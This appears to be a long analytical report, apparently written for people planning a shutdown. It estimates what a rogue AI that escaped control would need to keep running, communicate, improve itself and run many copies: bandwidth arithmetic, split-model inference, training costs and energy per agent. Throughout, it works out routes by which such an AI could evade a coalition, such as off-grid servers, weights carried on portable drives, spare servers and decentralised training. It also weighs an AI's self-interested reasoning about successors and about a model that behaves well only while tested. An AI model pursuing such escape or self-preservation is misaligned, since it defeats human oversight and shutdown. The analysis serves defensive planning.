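Even shutting down the grid, the last resort that Gruetzemacher describes, would stop most data centres only once their backup fuel ran out. A server with its own solar panels and a few spare parts could run for years without the grid.

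## What network links an AI needs

A server with its own power supply doesn't need a network connection to keep running. Once it holds the model's weights and the software to run them, it produces text using only its own chips and memory. For example, the finished copies in the 2026 experiment by Air and colleagues depended on nothing outside the machines they ran on.

Even a model too large for its machine's memory can run without a network if the machine reads the missing parts from its own drive. Willison (2026) reported in March that one user had run Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, this way on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. Another had run a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

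An AI also needs a network link to exchange text with the outside world, load its weights onto a new machine, and run one model across several machines.

### Text and weights

Network companies quote speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A token of English text is about four characters, or four bytes. An AI that writes 1,000 tokens a second therefore sends:

1,000 tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 32,000 bits a second, or 32 kbit/s

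A dial-up modem of the late 1990s was just fast enough for that. Spheron's server with eight B300 GPUs, which handled 64 requests at once, would need 66 kbit/s to send everything it wrote, about as much as one digital phone call.

Agents usually receive more data than they send. A web page with pictures is often 2 or 3 megabytes, about the same amount of data as 600,000 tokens of plain text. If 64 copies each opened one such page a minute, they would need about 21 Mbit/s, which an ordinary home connection can provide.

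Weights are much larger, but each machine has to download them only once. Downloading Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about 35 hours at 100 Mbit/s and 3.5 hours at 1 Gbit/s. The 27-billion-parameter model is 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which takes 18 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, or just under 20 with its scaling factors. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, this model set up working copies of itself across a chain of four machines, each with one 80-gigabyte chip, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

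Home connections can be slower than this. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 20 to 500 Mbit/s for people who lend their computers to shared AI networks. At 20 Mbit/s, transferring K3's weights would take a week. A coalition could slow such transfers, but network controls alone could not prevent them, because the whole file fits on a portable drive.

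### Splitting one model between servers

An AI demands the most from a network when it doesn't fit on a single machine. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer changes the list of numbers that represents a token and passes the result to the next. Engineers can put the first layers on one server, the next layers on another, and so on, so that only the list of numbers has to cross the network, once for each link. They can also split every layer across servers, but then the servers have to combine partial results several times per layer. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers generally consider splitting layers impractical over long distances, while passing a token between servers takes only a few kilobytes.

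Greenblatt brought this up in the 2024 LessWrong exchange about rogue AIs. He guessed that a leading model might take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, which is too much for one server with eight H100s but would fit on 8 to 12 of them. He thought a normal data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte a second could join the servers. Another participant had done a rough calculation for a larger model:

1. The model has 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, so it takes up 10 terabytes. Twenty servers with eight H100s each have 12.8 terabytes of memory, and each holds a twentieth of the model.
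2. The list that represents a token has 32,768 numbers. At one byte per number, each server sends the next one about 32 kilobytes per token.
3. A link of 1 gigabyte a second can carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. The participant halved this to 15,000 to be realistic.
4. The model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, or 2.5 trillion. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 5 trillion operations, and each server does 250 billion of them.
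5. At 15,000 tokens a second, each server performs 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eight H100s can perform about 16 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits, so the servers use 20 to 25 per cent of their capacity.

The participant concluded that a link of this speed would probably work, but only just. That seems too pessimistic for a rogue AI. Chips that generate text spend most of their time reading memory, so they rarely calculate at close to their top speed. Spheron's server used only about 1 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. A rate of 15,000 tokens a second is nearly a billion words a day.

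A measurement by Chen and colleagues suggests that the estimate of what links can carry is roughly right. They split a 30-billion-parameter model between three gaming cards and limited the connections to 20 Mbit/s. Each token's list took up about 13 kilobytes, so a link could carry at most about 190 tokens a second. The system produced 67 tokens a second while handling 32 requests at once, about a third of the maximum. The participant assumed half the maximum, which was slightly generous.

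### Why sparse models waste more of the chips

The participant warned that the limit could become much tighter for a sparser model, which uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. The servers still need enough memory for every parameter and still pass on a list of the same size, but they have less to calculate while they wait for the next list. The blogger jianyuh (2026) describes the same problem in training. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so the chips have too little work to fill the time that communication takes.

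Kimi K3 is sparser still, using about one parameter in 27. If the ten-trillion-parameter model were that sparse, each server would perform 37 billion operations per token. With the same link, the chips would then be busy about 3.5 per cent of the time, so 160 H100s would do as much computation as about six running at full capacity.

A company would not want to pay for that, but the total output would still be 15,000 tokens a second, because the link would carry as many tokens as before. A rogue AI that needs the servers mainly for their memory might accept the waste.

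K3 also passes on less data than the model in the estimate. Moonshot's model card gives the length of K3's list as 7,168 numbers. At two bytes each, that is 14,336 bytes per token. Lockwood's *expert parallelism* gives the same figure for a DeepSeek model whose list is the same length. A link would need about 240 Mbit/s to carry the 2,073 tokens a second that Spheron's server produced. K3's real figure could be several times higher, because its later layers also use the results of earlier ones.

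### Why delay slows a single copy

A link can carry thousands of tokens a second and still leave each copy of the AI very slow. A model needs its last token before it can start on the next, so every token has to pass through all the servers in turn. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, express this as a formula:

time per token = computing time + (number of servers − 1) × delay per link

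In the LessWrong example, reading the active weights takes about 0.09 seconds per token across all twenty servers, which have 19 links between them. If each link adds 10 milliseconds, which is plausible for sites in the same region, a token takes 0.28 seconds. A copy then writes 3.5 tokens a second and needs an hour and a half for a 20,000-token answer. At 50 milliseconds per link, it writes about one token a second, and the same answer takes nearly six hours. More bandwidth would not help, because the signals would still take as long to arrive.

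To reach 15,000 tokens a second at the shorter delay, the servers would have to process about 4,200 texts at once. They have 2.8 terabytes of spare memory, or about 660 megabytes per text, which may be too little for long tasks. The arrangement therefore suits an AI with thousands of small, separate jobs much better than one that needs to solve a single hard problem quickly.

Network delay can slow a model considerably even when the computers running it are in one room. According to Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, four linked Mac Studios ran Kimi K2 at 5 tokens a second over a standard connection, and at 25 with software that cut the delay by 99 per cent. MindStudio, an AI software company, reports about 14.7 tokens a second for the much larger Kimi K3 on four Mac Studios with 2 terabytes of memory in total. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter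 LLM Locally* describes a similar set-up with four small desktops. A supplier with machines like these could run a very large model over a few short cables, without an internet connection.

Over longer distances, speculative decoding can help, because the servers check several guessed tokens in each pass. If they accept four tokens per pass, the links in the example add about 48 milliseconds per token instead of 190. Song and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 2.59 times, though they used small models and machines with very fast connections. Chen and colleagues found that the method can slow generation on slow links, because the servers must also send data for guesses they later reject. Their system switched it off at 500 Mbit/s and below.

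A different kind of model might avoid most of the delay. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes one that produces a whole passage in a single trip through the machines, but the largest tests did not use trained models. An escaped AI would have to train a new model to use this design.

Splitting a model also makes it easier to stop. An AI spread over twenty servers stops when any one of them goes offline, while an AI on one machine needs only one supplier to keep serving it. Sun and colleagues describe a system called Petals that can replace a lost server without restarting the text being generated, but the replacement still has to load its share of the weights. In the LessWrong example, each share is 500 gigabytes, which takes eight minutes to load at 1 gigabyte a second and 11 hours at 100 Mbit/s. Unless the AI kept spare servers with the weights already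 loaded, a coalition could stop it repeatedly by finding one server at a time.

### A simulation with much heavier traffic

A simulation in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) seems to contradict the LessWrong estimate. It covered four large mixture-of-experts models, including K3, on 32 chips. Communication took up an average of 89.9 to 95.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model, even though the network links carried 400 Gbit/s, 50 times as much as the link in the estimate.

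The main reason is that Yuan and colleagues split up every layer instead of giving each server whole layers. Their chips have to exchange data about four times per layer, twice to combine partial results and twice to send tokens to the right experts and back. For K3, their formulas imply that each chip exchanges about 2.7 megabytes per token under the division that worked best. That is nearly 200 times the 14 kilobytes that would cross a link if each server had its own layers.

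Other choices also raised the share of time spent on communication. The simulated chips never calculated and communicated at the same time, whereas real systems try to. The connections inside each machine were slow for AI servers, at 64 gigabytes a second per chip. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) gives 450 for a group of Nvidia chips from the H100's generation. And the simulation covered a model reading 4,096 tokens at once, not writing them one by one.

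Yuan and colleagues compared the simulated network with a real cluster on one type of exchange, and the times differed by only 4.9 per cent. For K3, the slowest arrangement of the chips took nearly 16 times as long as the fastest.

Splitting each layer across machines would be far too slow over the internet. K3 would need about 370 exchanges for every token, so at 10 milliseconds each, a token would take 3.7 seconds. The LessWrong commenter thought home connections were far too slow for scattered machines to replace a cluster. The commenter was right about this method, and right that a single copy would be slow. But scattered machines can still produce a lot of text in total if each one holds its own set of whole layers. Training over slow links is a separate problem, because the machines also have to exchange changes to the weights.

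### What cutting the network does

Slowing a rogue AI's connection would affect its activities very unevenly. The table gives upper limits and ignores delay.

| Use | 1 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on one machine | no link needed | no link needed | no link needed |
| Exchanging text, tokens per second | 31,000 | 3.1 million | 31 million |
| Loading the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 30 hours | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
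| Loading Kimi K3 | 144 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| LessWrong example, each server with its own layers, tokens per second | 4 | 380 | 3,800 |
| Kimi K3 with every layer cut up, tokens per second | 0.05 | 5 | 47 |

At 1 Mbit/s, a large AI could hardly copy itself or run across several sites, but it could still send far more text than Spheron's server produces. A coalition would have to cut the connection almost completely to stop it from sending text, because even 2.4 kbit/s, the data speed of older satellite phones, is enough for 75 tokens a second.

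Cutting every network link would stop an AI from acting on the outside world. It could not earn money, pay its supplier, break into other computers or persuade anyone off site. An AI whose computation was split between sites would stop running. Separate copies at different sites could each follow a plan they had agreed on before, but they could no longer share results or change their plans together.

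An AI on one machine, or on several in the same room, would keep running without an outside connection. It could go on writing software or working on a research problem using its stored data, and wait for someone to reconnect it. It might not be fully cut off if its supplier was willing to help. Spheron's server writes about 700 megabytes a day, which a person could carry out on a memory stick.

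## What continuing to improve takes

An AI that has lost its network connection could still work on improving its capabilities. Its progress would depend largely on how much computing power it had. Keeping better notes requires almost none, while training a new large model on one server would take nearly two centuries.

### More from an unchanged model

The improvements that need the least computing power don't change the model's weights. The AI can record what worked, write reusable tools, or speed up the software that runs it, using computing power only to generate tokens.

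Such additions can matter a great deal. Kimi K3 answered 43.5 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 59.8 per cent with them, according to a comparison that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published on the page for its own model, *GLM-5.3*. The gain of 16 points is larger than the 10 points by which K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 when neither had tools. The tools for this test are usually web search and a program for calculations. An AI without a network link would lose web search, though it could keep a library on disk.

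Extra working time also helps. Z.ai's page includes results from ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to turn a software weakness into a working attack. K3 solved 36 tasks with a two-hour limit per task and 70 with a six-hour limit. But GLM-5.3 solved 105 with the two-hour limit, so tripling K3's time did not make up for the difference between the models.

### Newer weights from another developer

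A rogue AI could improve without doing any training by replacing its model with a newer open-weight one that another company has already paid to train. GLM-5 scored 146.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in February 2026, and GLM-5.2, which is about the same size, scored 152.0 in June. An AI that switched from one to the other would have gained nearly 6 points on the same machine. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little under 5 points every four months.

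Models that run on gaming cards have improved similarly. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 130.8 in March 2025, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 142.4 thirteen months later.

This route works only while developers keep publishing their weights. A shutdown coalition could ask the few companies that publish models near the frontier to stop. The coalition could not recall files people had already downloaded, so the AI would still have the best model published up to that point, but it would have to make any further progress itself.

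### The arithmetic of further training

The rule of thumb for training, written as a formula, is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations produce the model's output, and the other four calculate how to change each weight. A server with eight H100s running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²³ a year. That amount, one server-year, is a convenient unit for comparing projects.

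Some useful training takes much less than a server-year. The company Covenant AI had a 72-billion-parameter model that could only continue a text, and taught it to follow instructions by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). By the formula, this took 6.4 × 10²¹ operations, which one server could do in 23 days.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the planned change to each weight and a record of earlier changes as well as the weight itself. Training a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 45 terabytes, or about 20 servers with eight B300s each, although one such server can run it. Engineers can avoid most of the extra memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, but this usually limits how much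 the model can learn.

Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing. Spheron's server with eight B300s, which generated 2,073 tokens a second, would generate about 65 billion in a year, enough for 650,000 attempts at long tasks if each takes 100,000 tokens. Training on all that text would take only about 0.4 H100 server-years.

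### How much GLM-5.3 gained from further training

GLM-5.3 is the best recent example of how much a model can gain from further training. Z.ai released it in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. The two share a base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to the training that followed. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose from 4.6 to 28.3 per cent, and the number of ExploitGym tasks solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105. The score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools rose less, from 54.7 to 62.5 per cent. Further training may do more for skills that a model can practise than for what it knows.

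GLM-5.3 also ranks near the top of open-weight models in an outside test. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated it level with Kimi K3 in August, although K3 has nearly four times as many parameters.

Z.ai's page gives no figure for the computing power this took. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company crediting "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them." An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and automatic scoring. If Z.ai had used 1,000 H100s for the two months between the releases, that would be 21 server-years, but the real number could be much higher or lower.

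A rogue AI would also need training environments, which someone has to build and check. A capable AI might write many of them itself. Interconnects attributes much of Z.ai's success to the company's skill, and says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models. So the example shows that a fixed base model can improve a great deal in two months, but it does not show that a single server could produce that improvement.

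PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can train small models further with limited computing power. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 per cent, so AIs that anyone can download can already do some of this work.

### Whether experiments or ideas limit AI research

To improve on what others have published, an AI has to do research. People disagree about how fast AI-led research could go if computing power stayed the same. Some think progress depends mainly on how many experiments researchers can run, while others think it depends mainly on good ideas, which a capable AI could supply in large numbers.

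Experiments matter because nobody can reliably predict which changes to a model will help. In 2026, Dendrite Holdings held a 70-day contest in which participants kept trying to improve a shared 10-billion-parameter model. According to Dendrite's *Teutonic-I 10B*, only 203 of 2,163 challengers, or about 9 per cent, beat the best version so far. If research is half thinking and half waiting for results, even an AI that thinks infinitely fast would only do research twice as fast.

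Small experiments can mislead too, because some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Microsoft (2026) describes testing every decision about its model MAI-Thinking-1 on "ladders", which usually means a series of trial models of increasing size. An AI with one server could not train the larger trial models, because they need too much computing power.

Developers also spend as if computing power were scarce. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about 85,000 times the cost of renting one server with eight B300s for a year. Much of the money pays for serving customers, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

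People who emphasise ideas reply that better judgement can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. If it had raised the success rate in the contest from 9 per cent to 45, the participants would have needed a fifth as many attempts for the same number of improvements. A good researcher also stops failing runs early and learns more from each experiment.

Experiments that used little computing power have led to large gains in at least one project. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes how the company Macrocosmos developed a system for training models over the internet. Between August 2025 and April 2026, it ran over 700 experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using almost 15 trillion tokens in total. The system became roughly ten times as fast, and within a month the company was using it on models up to 67 times larger. By the formula, all of those experiments together took 1.3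 server-years, or about 17 hours each on one server. However, they dealt with engineering problems such as slow links, and solutions to those carry over to large models more easily than discoveries about how models learn.

Z.ai's record supports the same view. According to Interconnects, the company probably uses its computing power far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have far greater resources. But Interconnects also says the American companies very likely have much better unreleased models. If so, comparing public models understates how much their extra computing power helps.

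*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to settle part of the question. If AI takes over AI research and ideas are the main limit, test scores should start rising faster. In simulations, the paper's method could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it would not detect faster progress by a rogue AI that did not share its test scores.

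Both sides mostly have in mind a company with a large number of chips. A rogue AI with one server could run few experiments and would have little time to think, because both use the same chips. K3 barely fits on eight B300s, so an AI of that size would have to unload itself before each experiment and could not think about the results until it had loaded itself again. A second server would solve this problem, but the AI could still run only about 500 experiments a year of the size Cruz describes. That might be enough to make its own software faster or its tools better, but it is very unlikely to be enough to overtake companies that run thousands of such experiments and then check the results at full size.

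### Training a new large model

Suppose an AI wanted to train a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the number Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1:

6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² = 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

This would take one server about 190 years. To finish in 100 days, the AI would need about 5,400 H100s. At the November rental price of about $17.50 an hour for eight H100s, the run would cost about $29 million, not counting failed attempts. The text alone would fill 120 terabytes at four bytes per token, which would take nearly four months to download at 100 Mbit/s.

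A smaller model takes less computing power to train. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai started the model's training with a collection of 27 trillion tokens, and SemiAnalysis says the model has 40 billion active parameters. On those figures, its initial training would have taken about 64 server-years.

| Project | Operations | Time on one server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching Covenant-72B to follow instructions | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 23 days |
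| Macrocosmos's 700 small experiments | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| Covenant-72B from scratch | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.7 years |
| GLM-5, initial training | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 years |
| A model like Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | about 190 years |

### How fast training gets cheaper

These numbers fall as researchers find better methods. Ho and colleagues used around 40 tests to rate about 200 models on a single scale, then separated the effect of more computing power from that of better software. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the 190 server-years would shrink to 31 after one year, 5 after two and less than one after three.

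Other estimates range from threefold to 57-fold a year. The threefold figure rests on data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only initial training. Calculations for models from 2023 to 2025, which include the effect of further training, give 16-fold or 57-fold depending on how the results are averaged. These higher figures are shaky, since the same calculations gave anything from twofold to 30,000-fold a year for separate levels of capability. Critics also suspected that models that used a great deal of computing power for their ability, such as xAI's Grok 3, made later models look too efficient. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other suspect model lowered the 57-fold estimate to 44-fold but did not change the 16-fold one.

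Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because the developer already knows it can be done and can train on the older model's answers. The high estimates describe this catching up. An AI trying to go beyond every existing model has no model to copy, so it should expect slower gains in efficiency.

If the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, it would take nearly five years before one server could train K3's equal in a year or less. If it fell 16-fold a year, it would take a little under two. But an AI that already runs K3 gains nothing by reproducing it. At the sixfold rate, it would have to wait nearly three years to do so, and by then the best models would be about 40 points ahead of K3 on Epoch's index if the present trend continued. That is a wider gap than the 31 points between K3 and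 the original GPT-4. More efficient training would help the AI more if it trained a better model instead, but it would still be competing with developers who have the same methods and thousands of times as many chips.

### Training over ordinary internet links

A rogue AI without a data centre might try to train on many small machines together. In the usual method, each machine holds a copy of the model, trains on different text, and shares its updates with the others after every step. Ordinary internet links are much too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, each exchange would take about eight days, and the full training would take 5,000 years.

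Researchers have reduced the traffic in two main ways. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine takes many steps by itself before it exchanges anything. Its inventors went up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality. The machines can also send a compressed version of their changes. In the training of Covenant-72B, each machine took 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position:

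uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

The second number is 146 times smaller. The machine keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round, so small changes eventually get sent too. In theory, the two techniques together would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch's example to about 14 months.

Up to 20 participants at a time trained Covenant-72B, each with at least eight B200 chips. They alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchanging data, which kept the chips busy about 94.5 per cent of the time on links of 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. The model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, a data-centre model from 2023, on several tests. At the $50 an hour that Cruz gives for each participant's chips, the run would have cost roughly $1.6 million. A rogue AI would have little reason to repeat the run while it could download much better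 models for free.

Every participant in such a run has to hold the entire model. Another approach splits the model between machines, so people with a single gaming card can take part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards, trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The system compressed the data passing between layers about a hundredfold and kept working while machines joined and left. For the same computing power, it did 63 per cent as much training as a group of H100s in one place. By the training formula, one server with eight H100s could have done the same work in about three months, so a few hundred home computers can be less useful than a few such servers.

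Training runs for larger models have so far been either short or poorly documented. Macrocosmos trained its 100-billion-parameter Orion model on 48 A100s in five American data centres, at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At that pace, training on the roughly 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B would have taken about five and a half years. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbit/s links in July 2025, and has begun to repeat the training in public.

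Large companies are working on similar methods with faster connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for the usual method. It also let Google combine older and newer chips, which would help anyone who has to use whatever hardware is available.

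Adding machines makes DiLoCo less efficient. According to Epoch, going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the computing power would, and with 10,000 machines training might need six times as many operations. Epoch still thinks very large runs are technically feasible and that the harder problem is collecting enough chips. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a 300th of the speed of a leading data centre. The settings Lidin and colleagues published imply only a tenth of that speed, which would make the data centre more than 3,000 times as fast as the network.

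Epoch uses Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, as a guide to how large such networks could become. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the amount in the example based on K3. Epoch found that training over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs, but did not expect it to catch up this decade. The growth may already have slowed, since Covenant-72B used no more computing power than the largest earlier runs in Epoch's estimate, and Agora, four months later, used much less.

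*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large data centres as an attractive lever for governing AI, and training over the internet would weaken that lever. However, the networks built so far recruit openly and reward their contributors. A rogue AI would have to do the same or find another way to get thousands of people to lend it their machines. A coalition could warn those people or cut off their payments without having to find every machine.

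### Whether an AI would want a successor

An AI that cares about the future has a reason to be careful about improving itself. If it trains or downloads a more capable model with different goals, that model might work against it or switch it off. Human developers have not solved this problem for the AIs they build.

The risk differs greatly between the methods. Notes and tools leave the weights as they are, so the AI's goals probably stay much the same. Further training changes the weights, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Z.ai writes that GLM-5.3's hacking ability developed faster than it had expected, and goals might shift just as unexpectedly. Downloading another model takes fewer resources than most ways of becoming more capable, but it is also one of the riskiest for the AI, because the downloaded model might share none of its goals.

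A cautious AI might keep its old model in charge and use a newer one only for particular jobs. It would then have to supervise a system more capable than itself, which might hide mistakes or pursue other aims. It could test the newer model first, but a capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

There are also reasons to think an AI would accept a successor. It might care that a task gets finished, but not which model finishes it. It might believe, rightly or wrongly, that it knows how to pass on its goals. It might not think about the problem at all, since skill at programming doesn't guarantee good judgement about one's own future. And an AI that expects to lose its host or fall too far behind to catch up has less to lose by gambling on a successor.

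Nobody has observed an escaped AI making this choice, so a coalition should not count on one holding back. If several rogue AIs were at large, the careful ones might decline to upgrade while a reckless one went ahead, and the coalition would then have to deal with the reckless one.

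## What acting at scale takes

A rogue AI that cannot safely improve itself can still do more by running more copies. If each copy works as an agent on its own task, a simple division gives the number one server can run:

agents per server = tokens the server writes per second ÷ tokens each agent needs per second

Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts and generates 5,000 tokens a second, and each agent needs 50 tokens a second, or about 2,250 words a minute. The server can run 100 agents at 100 watts each, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. A million agents would need 10,000 servers and 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

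These are round numbers, and measurements of real machines change the answer enormously.

### What real servers deliver

Spheron's server with eight B300s ran Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2,073 tokens a second, enough for 41 agents at 240 watts each. A million agents would need about 24,000 of these servers and 240 megawatts. The test handled 64 requests at only 32 tokens a second each, so an AI that accepted this speed could run 64 agents per server and a million agents on 15,600 servers. A busy server can draw up to 14.5 kilowatts, which would raise the power for 24,000 servers to 350 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment add another 20 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

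Lambda got 298 tokens a second from two B200 servers running K3, which is enough for three agents per server. At that rate, a million agents would need 3.4 gigawatts of power.

The number of agents a chip can support also depends on how much text they have to read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers Nvidia's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips all running Kimi K2.6, a smaller model than K3. It estimates that they could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each 1,000-token answer followed 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it followed 128,000. At those rates, eight chips could support 940 agents with short inputs or 24 with long ones.

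Agents that write software usually have long inputs, because each request includes a record of the earlier steps. In Together AI's *Coding agent benchmarks*, requests contained 45,000 to 200,000 tokens and answers averaged about 450.

Some published speeds include these inputs, which makes them easy to misread. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* lists 6,083 tokens a second for each B300 when every user gets 50, or about 48,700 for a server. This speed counts text that agents read as well as text they write, and the server mostly reuses work it did on the input in earlier steps. The median input in these tests is 140,000 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. If the answers were as short as Together AI's, only about one token in 312 would be new output. The server would then write about 156 tokens a second, enough for three agents that never paused, rather than the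 more than 970 agents you would get by dividing 48,700 by 50.

Real agents pause, for instance while they wait for a program to finish or a person to reply. If they wrote only a fifth of the time, the same server could run about 15 of them.

| Basis | Tokens written per second by eight chips | Agents at 50 tokens a second | Power per agent | Power for a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6, short inputs | 47,000 | 940 | 11 W | 11 MW |
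| Round-number example | 5,000 | 100 | 100 W | 100 MW |
| Spheron, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,073 | 41 | 240 W | 240 MW |
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6, long inputs | 1,200 | 24 | 425 W | 425 MW |
| SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3, converted to output | 156 | 3 | 3.2 kW | 3.2 GW |
| Lambda, Kimi K3 | 149 | 3 | 3.4 kW | 3.4 GW |

All the rows are based on 10 kilowatts for eight chips. The highest figure is about 300 times the lowest, so a single number for the power an AI agent needs leaves out most of the range. For a model of K3's size on new chips, a few hundred megawatts per million agents is a reasonable middle estimate.

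An AI that had to use second-hand H100s would probably need several times as much electricity as one with newer chips to do the same work. IT Brief New Zealand reports NVIDIA's claim that its GB300 systems do up to ten times as much work per watt on Kimi K2.6 as the H100's generation. NVIDIA wants to sell the newer chips, though, and "up to" allows for much smaller gains.

An AI also has to choose between many slow agents and a few fast ones. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*, each chip handled 6,234 tokens a second when each user got 30 tokens a second, and 1,247 when each user got 150. Making each agent five times as fast cut the chip's total output to a fifth and the number of agents it could run to a twenty-fifth.

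### How much work one agent does

The figure of 50 tokens a second is a guess about how much text it takes to do a job. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 100 tokens a second during a 40-hour week and concludes that the world could support about 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* instead divides the tokens that OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person processes when reading, thinking and writing. It estimates about 7 million workers in October 2025, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The two estimates are almost equal even though one covers a single company and the other the whole world, which shows how much they depend on the definition of a worker.

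An agent that writes 50 tokens a second all day produces 4.3 million, which is within the range of estimates for people who use AI at work. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees used about a million output tokens each per day, and that some Apple engineers could spend enough to buy 5 million a day from Claude Opus 4.7. This is a rough check, because the employees were still doing part of the work themselves, and an agent working alone might need more. The number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is poorly measured, according to the forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*.

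The number of agents a server can run will probably rise quickly. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An escaped AI that kept its old weights and server would gain much less.

### Karnofsky's argument about copies

Training an advanced AI takes so much computation that the same amount could run a vast number of copies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes this argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's needs partly from the human brain, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second:

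10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could run about 300 million copies of the AI for a year with as much computation as training took. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware. Karnofsky argues that the copies could defeat people without being cleverer than them, as long as the copies cooperated.

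The same calculation gives far smaller numbers for today's models. Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, so the computation used for training could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model like K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens, that is 90 trillion tokens, enough for about 57,000 agents to write 50 tokens a second for a year. This figure is too high, because chips might use 40 per cent of their arithmetic capacity in training but used only about 1 per cent in Spheron's test. Adjusting for that difference leaves about 1,400 agents.

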